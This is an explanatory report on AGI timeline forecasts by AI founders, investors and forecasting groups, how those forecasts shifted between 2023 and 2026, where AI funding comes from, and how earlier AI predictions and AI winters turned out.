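# Predictions of near-term AGI by founders and investors, and their effect on AI funding

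## What is an AGI timeline, and who pays for AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people can. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI will arrive. The founders of the leading AI companies regularly give timelines, most of them short. Hundreds of billions of dollars a year go into AI, and many people assume that talk of imminent AGI helps bring in that money. Testing this assumption requires knowing exactly what a founder claimed and whose funding decisions the claim could have influenced.

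Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the term "AGI" to researchers outside the mainstream who kept working on thinking machines through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point in the field's cycle of boom and bust. Ben Goertzel, one of those researchers, remembers that people took you for "a nutcase" if you talked about building such machines. Business leaders have since taken over the term, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

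### Four definitions of the target

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system needn't be good at everything to meet this definition, but it must do better than people, not just equal them, at most of the work they are paid for. "Most" is open to argument, since it could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. "Work" is too, because a great deal of paid work is physical and it is unclear whether a system without a body could qualify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in 2026 that focus less on AGI, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the charter's definition is still the one people usually cite.

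Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and has a much longer definition. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use everything a remote worker can (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet) and work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it must also be enough to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Because of this hardware condition, a model could be intelligent enough and still not qualify if its owner had too few chips.

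Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so high scores on narrow tests don't count. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Running it would require training a new model on old texts, because ordinary chatbots were trained on text that covers general relativity.

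Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, distinguishes two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Under the proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

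Musser points out that how general a system is and how intelligent it is are separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. These definitions therefore don't quite fit on a single scale from minimal AGI up to powerful AI. Legg's minimal AGI needs only ordinary ability, but with no gaps, while Amodei's powerful AI needs extraordinary ability, but only in *most* relevant fields. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, and minimal AGI won't necessarily come first.

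OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The model can work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as an office worker does, and it produces finished documents. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the launch with the charter's definition of AGI and reported that OpenAI thought the model likely marked the onset of AGI. But OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

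Even if Brockman is right that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, it could still fail the definition of AGI that Hassabis and Legg use. Two weeks after the launch, they helped to found the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that its directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and that they think today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare AGI achieved. These views are compatible with Brockman's, because a system can do most paid work better than people and still fail at a simple task that nobody pays for.

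It is unclear whether Brockman is right by the charter's own standard. Goertzel tried Astra and told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, though an employer might well call that outperforming. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

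### The parts of a forecast

A usable timeline has a target, a date and a probability. For example, Legg once put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. The date is still ambiguous, since "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and a one-year difference is large in a forecast of about two years.

The charter contains another example. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This condition includes a target, a window and a probability, but it doesn't specify who would estimate the probability, which OpenAI leaves to case-by-case agreements.

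Most public statements have fewer parts than this. When Hassabis speaks of two to three years, listeners get a target and a range but no probability. And a bare date can be any of several things. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030 and 7 percent in 2031, and spreads the remaining 50 percent over later decades and the possibility that it never comes. This forecaster can truthfully say all of the following:

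- AGI could come as early as 2027.
- The single most likely year is 2028.
- AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2031.

The last of these gives the median. Let F(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. The median is the year in which F reaches one half, and the most likely year is the one in which F rises most. An "as early as" date is only a year by which F is above zero, by an amount the speaker doesn't state.

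"AGI could come by 2027" and "my median is 2027" are different claims. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent can make the first claim, and so can someone who thinks it is 60 percent. A median of 2027 means the speaker puts the chance at 50 percent. The forecaster in the example would accept the "could" claim but reject the median, because 50 percent is five times their own estimate. If 2028 begins without AGI, the "could" claim is still not wrong, since almost no outcome could contradict it. Someone with a 2027 median will have missed on an even-odds prediction, which is unremarkable once but would suggest poor forecasting if it happened repeatedly.

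Amodei makes three kinds of claim in one essay. The first is an "as early as" claim that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it might also be considerably further out. He later makes a stronger claim, that there is a "decent chance" it arrives within one to two years and a "very strong chance" it arrives within the next few. These are probabilities expressed in words, and one reader may take a "decent chance" to mean 20 percent while another takes it to mean 50. The third claim is conditional. Amodei argues that if AI continues to improve exponentially, it can only be a few years before it is better than people at essentially everything, and he grants that the improvement may not continue. A conditional forecast has to be discounted before it is compared with an ordinary one. Someone who is 90 percent sure of AGI by some date if the trend holds, and 60 percent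 sure that the trend will hold, is giving AGI a 54 percent chance by that date, plus the chance that the trend breaks and AGI arrives by then anyway.

Another ambiguity bears directly on money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, distinguishes between AI that *can* do the work, AI that organisations have put to work, and AI that has transformed society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also depends on employers adopting the machines, the median was 2116, 69 years later. Framing the question differently can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. The RAND study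 also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about timelines.

AI companies earn revenue when customers pay to use their products, so an investor can correctly forecast what AI will be able to do and still make a bad investment.

### Where the money comes from

People who say that AGI talk raises money usually have **venture capital** in mind. A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies. Its backers, mostly pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, commit money to a fund that runs for about ten years. The firm's partners choose the companies, usually in the first three to five years, and spend the rest of the fund's life helping them grow and selling the stakes. The firm typically charges around 2 percent of the fund a year and keeps about a fifth of the profits.

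Most of the companies a venture fund backs disappoint. If a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies and aims to triple its money, as many do, and nineteen of them return nothing, the twentieth must return sixty times the fund's investment in it. The partners therefore look for companies that might become enormous, and accept a high chance of failure. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI suits this business well, because a promise of civilisational change at some vague future date is nearly impossible to check and so keeps attracting investment. The paper is a theoretical reading of statements by AGI's promoters, so it shows that the promise suits the business, but not that it led to any particular investment.

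A ten-year fund that started in 2026 has to return money to its investors by the mid-2030s. To do that, it needs someone to buy the shares it holds at a high price. This can happen even if AGI hasn't arrived by then, because the buyer may be paying for AGI that is still to come.

The biggest deals are now too large for venture funds to finance alone. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025, led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, was the largest that any private technology company had raised, and few venture funds could supply more than a small fraction of that amount.

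Large technology companies also buy stakes in AI developers directly. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. At these companies, the chief executive and the board make the decision, and there is no fund that must close after ten years. A company hopes its stake will gain value, but it also gets some of the money back as sales, because the developer rents computers from it. Such a deal can make sense to an executive with no view on AGI, though Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI has included terms that depend on AGI.

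**Capital expenditure**, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is a separate decision. The main spenders are the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most data centres. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. Senior managers set these budgets and pay for them largely out of the profits of existing businesses, while shareholders who dislike the plan can sell their shares. The assets have to earn more than the cost of the money invested in them, and soon, because chips go out of date within several years. Ordinary demand for cloud computing could be enough to achieve this. Some insiders link the spending to more ambitious hopes. Constantin notes that in August 2026 a DeepMind executive tied it to machines that improve themselves.

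**Borrowing** brings in people with much less reason to care about AGI's potential rewards. Meta, the owner of Facebook, sold $30 billion of bonds in one offering in October 2025. The buyers of such bonds are largely insurers, pension funds and other asset managers, while banks and private credit funds make loans. Lenders receive interest and the original sum back, but no more if the borrower builds AGI, so they care about the chance of repayment. For a company like Meta, that depends on its existing advertising business. But when a loan pays for one data centre for one AI developer, repayment depends on whether the developer can keep paying the rent, so the lender is betting on the future of AI even if it doesn't intend to.

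The remaining source is the **sale of shares to the public**. A company files a prospectus with the securities regulator, its banks gauge demand among large investors, and together they settle on a price. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised $1.5 billion this way in March 2025. Buyers need the shares to do at least as well as others of similar risk, but they have no fixed deadline and can sell on any trading day. Some buyers make no decision about AI at all. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, so a pension saver can own part of an AI company without anyone having considered whether AGI is near.

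## Who says AGI is near, and how have their dates moved since 2023?

Many of the people who forecast AGI run or have invested in the companies that need this money. Some of the best-known sceptics also have interests of their own. The table lists forecasts whose deadlines had not passed by early December 2026, in order of target date. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have also named dates, some of which have passed.

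| Speaker | Date of statement | Wording | Definition | Target | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | His own judgement | End of 2026 | Runs OpenAI |
| Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | "AGI 2027" | None given | 2027 | Invests in AI start-ups |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65 percent, provisionally | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Co-founded DeepMind, now Google's |
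| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35 to 65 percent | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | Non-profit, sells no AI |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Two to three years | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Co-founded DeepMind, now Google's |
| Masayoshi Son | October 2023 | Within ten years | Ten times as intelligent as all people combined | 2033 | Heads SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor |
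| Yann LeCun | By January 2026 | About ten years | Able to replicate a human worker | Mid-2030s | Founded a rival kind of AI company |
| Gary Marcus | By January 2026 | About ten years | Able to replicate a human worker | Mid-2030s | Writes and speaks as a critic of AI |
| LEAP panel | June 2026 | Median forecast | Beats top experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at up to five times human cost | 2050 | None in common |

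### How individual forecasts have moved

Altman's dates have moved furthest. In May 2023 he and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. By January 2025 he was "confident we know how to build AGI" and suggested that it might arrive during the US presidential term ending in January 2029, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a *TIME* article. In August 2026 he told *TIME* that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI.

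The outer limit of these forecasts has moved up from 2033 to 2026, but the forecasts aren't the same kind of claim. Altman committed himself to almost nothing by saying "conceivably", while the August statement sets a firm deadline. Outsiders would struggle to verify that the deadline had been met, though, because the system can stay inside OpenAI, where they can't test it, and Altman decides whether it qualifies.

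Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have moved less than his language suggests. In early 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away, as 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that follows AI closely, recalled a year later. That meant 2028 to 2030, and he has also often said "around 2030". In October 2026 he said two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029, and added that he was "updating nearer and nearer". The new range is perhaps a year closer than "around 2030", but no closer than his early 2025 range, which was wider and began several months earlier.

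Legg has kept his date but raised the odds. Since 2011 he had given AGI an even chance by 2028, and in November 2026 he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033 if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI resembles Legg's *full* AGI, expects it before 2030. He is therefore more optimistic than Legg about full AGI, although Legg's date for minimal AGI is earlier.

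Son said in October 2023 that AGI would come within ten years and be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders to expect AI ten thousand times smarter than people within ten years. In January 2025, when he joined Altman at the White House to announce a $500 billion data-centre plan, he said AGI was coming very soon but gave no number of years. SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round about ten weeks later. Nobody has a test that could distinguish a machine ten thousand times smarter than a person from one a hundred times smarter, so it's hard to see how anyone could check the June 2024 prediction when the ten years are up.

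Benaich, of the venture firm Air Street Capital, gave even less detail. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* made nine predictions in October 2026, the last of which was just "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions a year later, but it is unclear how it could grade this one without a definition. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records, whose organisers defined AGI before asking for a date. The panel's median was 2050. The two dates are not directly comparable, because Benaich did not say what AGI has to be able to do, and because the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the releases and research results of the summer and autumn.

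Sceptics have also shortened their timelines. 80,000 Hours cites an article by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who noticed that "long" timelines had become very short. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist, used to think that AI able to replicate a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all. They now think it is probably about ten years away. They still disagree with Altman about the date, but a venture fund started in 2026 would be winding up at about the time they expect such AI.

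A financial stake doesn't predict a speaker's date very well. The AI Futures Project has no AI to sell and wants companies to pause development, yet its dates are about as early as Benaich's. LeCun also has a financial stake, though a much smaller one than Altman's. He left Meta to found a company pursuing an alternative to large language models, so he gains if investors come to doubt that today's models can reach human level. A sales motive can't explain every early forecast, since some come from people with nothing to sell, but how much it influences any particular founder remains unclear.

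### The Metaculus series

Individuals' predictions come at irregular intervals, and their definitions of AGI change. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and about 1,900 people have answered. They can revise their forecasts at any time, and Metaculus combines the answers into a running estimate.

To count, a single system must pass several tests that at least some people can pass. A copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, describes a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The assembly task makes this standard harder to meet than minimal AGI, which doesn't require one. The standard is easier in other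 ways, since a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

| When | Median forecast | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | Barnett |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
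| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |

80,000 Hours says the median moved 28 months later during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033. This comparison leaves out the earliest median, in February 2025. From then to January 2026, the median moved 43 months later. By December 2026 it had moved back to 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in February 2025. Over those nearly two years, the wait fell from just over five years to about three years and four months.

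These swings are smaller than the forecasters' uncertainty. In February 2025, they gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive between October 2026 and April 2038, a span of eleven and a half years. The largest swing in the median since then is less than a third of that. They also gave about a one-in-four chance that AGI would arrive before October 2026. It did not arrive by then under the question's criteria, which was the more likely outcome.

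### Why forecasts shortened and then lengthened in 2025

The optimism of early 2025 followed OpenAI's first **reasoning models**, o1 and o3. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

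In January 2025 Altman said that a forthcoming model had scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles with a pass mark of 85, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. Despite the test's name, passing it doesn't make a system AGI by any of the definitions above. In April Google DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on the risks of AGI, which treated the arrival of AGI by 2030 as a possibility. A co-founder of Anthropic called this notable in the newsletter Import AI (2025) because DeepMind was usually so understated.

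People had reason to expect that reasoning learned on puzzles would carry over to other tasks. When developers had earlier trained models to follow instructions, the skill carried over surprisingly well to tasks outside the training. If reasoning did the same, a model that had learned to think in mathematics could soon plan a project or run an office. During 2025 it became clear that this wasn't happening. The models were much better at mathematics, logic and code, but they couldn't book a flight or organise a successful event. A senior employee of an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened his AGI timeline, because it ruled out one plausible route to very rapid progress.

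The cost of thinking time was another disappointment. Reasoning models do better partly because they reason better and partly because they have longer to work on each question, and at first outsiders couldn't tell how much each contributed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worked from the limited public data, and 80,000 Hours puts the share that came from extra time at more than two-thirds. Developers pay for that time again with every question. They could afford to go from no thinking time to a minute, but going from one minute to ten or a hundred for everyday use would take more chips than the world has, so the gain was largely a one-off. Some agents already cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer, so another tenfold increase in their thinking time made no economic sense.

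Developers could instead have spent more on the training, which they pay for only once. But this kind of training wastes computing power, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated that it might be only a millionth as efficient as the older method of training models to predict the next word.

Doubts also resurfaced about **recursive self-improvement**, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Software engineering is only part of AI research, so even if code were free and instant, other parts of the work would soon limit progress. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A company whose AI writes 90 percent of its code may need all that help just to keep progressing at its old speed. The AI Futures Project left these diminishing returns out of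 its first model, and adding them made its predicted dates one to two years later.

Capabilities had not slowed down, although these arguments were sensible. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and found that the best available model improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. GPT-5, which many commentators called a failure, was on the faster trend. The main change in 2025 was in people's view of how long the sources of progress would last. The faster trend continued, but in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls being unsure in early 2025 whether it would, and often setting forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one.

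Some of the pessimism about cost was also too strong. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI in late 2024, and a year later it matched the result for $11. Epoch AI argued in reply to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so a cost that looks prohibitive at launch may soon be manageable. Ord's estimate of one part in a million relied on limited data from early models. Even if it is inefficient, reinforcement learning produced models that could complete programming tasks lasting hours, while older models almost never completed tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they ran.

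Median forecasts also swing so much for an arithmetical reason. 80,000 Hours calls 2028 to 2032 a possible make-or-break period. Until then, AI companies can grow by taking chips, electricity and staff from other uses, but by 2032 there may be little left to take. The next model might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, and investors would want strong evidence before paying for it. A forecaster who accepts this argument will expect AGI either fairly soon or after much slower progress, so the median can jump between the two.

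Suppose a forecaster's cumulative probability of AGI rises by four percentage points a year until it reaches 52 percent at the end of 2032, and by one point a year after that. The median date is the middle of 2032. If disappointing news then lowers the whole curve by four points, the total is 48 percent at the end of 2032 and doesn't reach 50 percent until the end of 2034, so the median moves two and a half years later. These numbers are invented, but any forecast that rises steeply and then flattens near 50 percent will behave this way.

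### Why forecasts shortened again in 2026

Coding agents, which can work through a programming job by themselves, writing and testing code as they go, changed the mood over the winter of 2025–26. Many people tried Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, and found that it did useful work. A Google engineer reported that in an hour it had reproduced a prototype of a system her team had spent a year exploring. On the same day in early February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Each company said its new model had helped substantially in its own development. Twelve days later, Anthropic released a smaller model that matched or beat the larger ones on important practical tests at a quarter of the cost.

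80,000 Hours argues that if models had become better at working alone, it was because Anthropic had trained them specifically for that, and not because skill at mathematics had spread to everything else, as people had hoped in early 2025. In February 2026 it also doubted that the technology was advancing any faster. Many small improvements in data, training and software may have added up until the agents were worth paying for. Many people then noticed at once, which can make steady progress feel like a sudden leap. Based on past swings, 80,000 Hours thought the change in mood would probably turn out larger than the change in capabilities.

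Later results gave the optimists stronger support. The evaluation group METR rates programming tasks by how long they take a person, then measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected models to reach three-hour tasks at 80 percent success by the end of 2026, and models exceeded that length in April, according to Todd. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026, while Todd had expected 97 percent in 2030.

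In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, call that estimate the biggest single influence on their new dates. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

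They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

Several calculations point to similar dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives the middle of 2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the results start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error there would affect several of them. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain mistakes,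 though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

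Metaculus users now list the AI Futures Project's post among the factors that bring AGI closer, and a loss of funding after an AI bubble bursts among those that would delay it. If they are right, funding and timelines affect each other, which makes it harder to separate cause from effect.

### Is AI speeding up Google's research?

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, though AI had begun to automate some parts of it with people still involved. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's account of the report, and DeepMind's internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but Google attributed this to more computing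 power and organisational investment.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind in August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech reported this explanation under the headline *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?") (2026).

The two accounts can both be true up to a point. End-to-end acceleration means that the whole process, from research idea to better model, has become faster. AI could do much of the work at DeepMind without such acceleration if, as the sceptics argued in 2025, progress now needs more help just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu could then truthfully say that the latest Gemini models depended on AI's contribution. The accounts of why the models improved are harder to reconcile, since Google's report credited computing power and investment for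 Argon's unusually high score.

Each account was also convenient at the time. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would raise awkward questions about whether Google's precautions were adequate. Kavukcuoglu, meanwhile, had a reputation to rebuild. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of regaining the lead, and self-improvement is an attractive explanation for a comeback because it implies that more gains will follow. The October report is stronger evidence for a timeline because it compares rates of progress over time, while Kavukcuoglu offered a judgement about causes and gave no measured speed-up. But the report covers only one company, and Anthropic may well be moving faster.

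## How have earlier predictions turned out?

Researchers have forecast human-level AI since the 1950s, and nearly all of the early dates they gave were far too soon. But later writers have misquoted some of the most famous forecasts, and historians disagree about how much funding the field lost because of the failures.

### The first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with Allen Newell, to a meeting of researchers who applied mathematics to management. Both men were founders of AI, and Simon later won a Nobel prize in economics. They had a program that could find proofs of mathematical theorems. Simon argued that computers would soon move beyond problems with a known method of solution to the vaguer ones that executives settle by judgement. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four predictions he made for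 the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

None of the predictions in the 1957 speech had come true by 1967, the end of its ten-year deadline. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the speech. AI systems now discover and prove important theorems, but they started about half a century after the deadline. Psychologists still mostly write their theories in words rather than as computer programs.

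Simon judged the speech's predictions more favorably. In an email discussion with Rapaport the year after Kasparov's defeat, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Perhaps he was thinking of their direction, which was right about chess and theorems, but they also specified a date.

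Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes it from a 1960 text. He thinks the forecast sounds less extreme in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services where customers want to deal with a person, so he may not have meant human-level AI in the modern sense. He was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980, or by 1985 counting from the book.

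The most extreme forecast of the period may have been fabricated. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built in California. It quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up".

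Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach. One of Shakey's developers, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also claimed that Shakey, suitably equipped, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's memory of his own views may not be reliable either, but a quotation this doubtful shouldn't count against him.

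In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good gave more specific dates. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier date.

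The founders weren't typical of their profession. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent expected them to take longer. By 2022, only the last group's prediction still held.

Some outsiders also judged the field well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked its methods in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected a weak argument but found the criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the report as one of its five case studies. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, listened to Minsky's bets about what machines would eventually read and asked, "how long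 do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Other sceptics argued badly. The librarian Mortimer Taube held that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out intelligent machines, but never explained why it didn't also rule out intelligent brains.

### Did failed promises cause the AI winters?

The usual story of the AI winters is that researchers promised too much, failed to deliver, and lost their funding. This is partly true.

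The pattern of unmet promises followed by funding cuts fits machine translation best. In 1966 an American advisory committee known as ALPAC reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The pattern also fits Britain, where the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI in 1973 and complained that its results had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. The British government stopped supporting AI research in all but two universities. The translation researchers, however, had promised a useful tool, so their failure is weak evidence of what happens when someone misses a date for human-level AI.

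The causes are harder to separate in the United States. DARPA, the military research agency, cut its AI funding at about the time of Lighthill's report. But Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the agency's research to have a military purpose, and this would have hurt basic AI research whatever Simon and Minsky had predicted. Funding for neural networks largely ended after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved mathematically in 1969 that simple versions had serious limits, a result unrelated to any missed deadline.

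It isn't clear that the 1970s were an AI winter overall. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes", because hopes for practical applications kept total funding up. Muehlhauser's history can show that some cuts followed disappointments, but not how much funding the disappointments cost, because he did not set out to collect funding figures.

The boom of the 1980s came from **expert systems**, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it about $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

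In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded by forming a research consortium to protect its competitiveness, and the Alvey report led Britain to restore the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The Japanese plan therefore influenced American funding years before anyone could know whether it would work. The project ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines its planners had hoped for.

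By then the market for expert systems had collapsed too. The rules were expensive to maintain, the programs failed on unforeseen cases, and cheap general-purpose workstations undercut the specialised computers many of them ran on. Vendors had oversold the technology, which contributed to the collapse, but their promises were about business software. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computing power. The field attracted billions of dollars and lost much of it while hardly anyone was predicting AGI.

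Researchers were already worried about this during the boom. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations might end in disaster and urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI winter". In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had told *Fortune* that when money was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". His is only one recollection, but it suggests that bold claims can be a result of scarce funding as well as a cause of new funding.

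### Armstrong and Sotala's study

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to assess how well people forecast AI in general, which a handful of famous quotations can't show. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature for them. Of those predictions, 95 gave a timeline for AI with abilities comparable to a person's.

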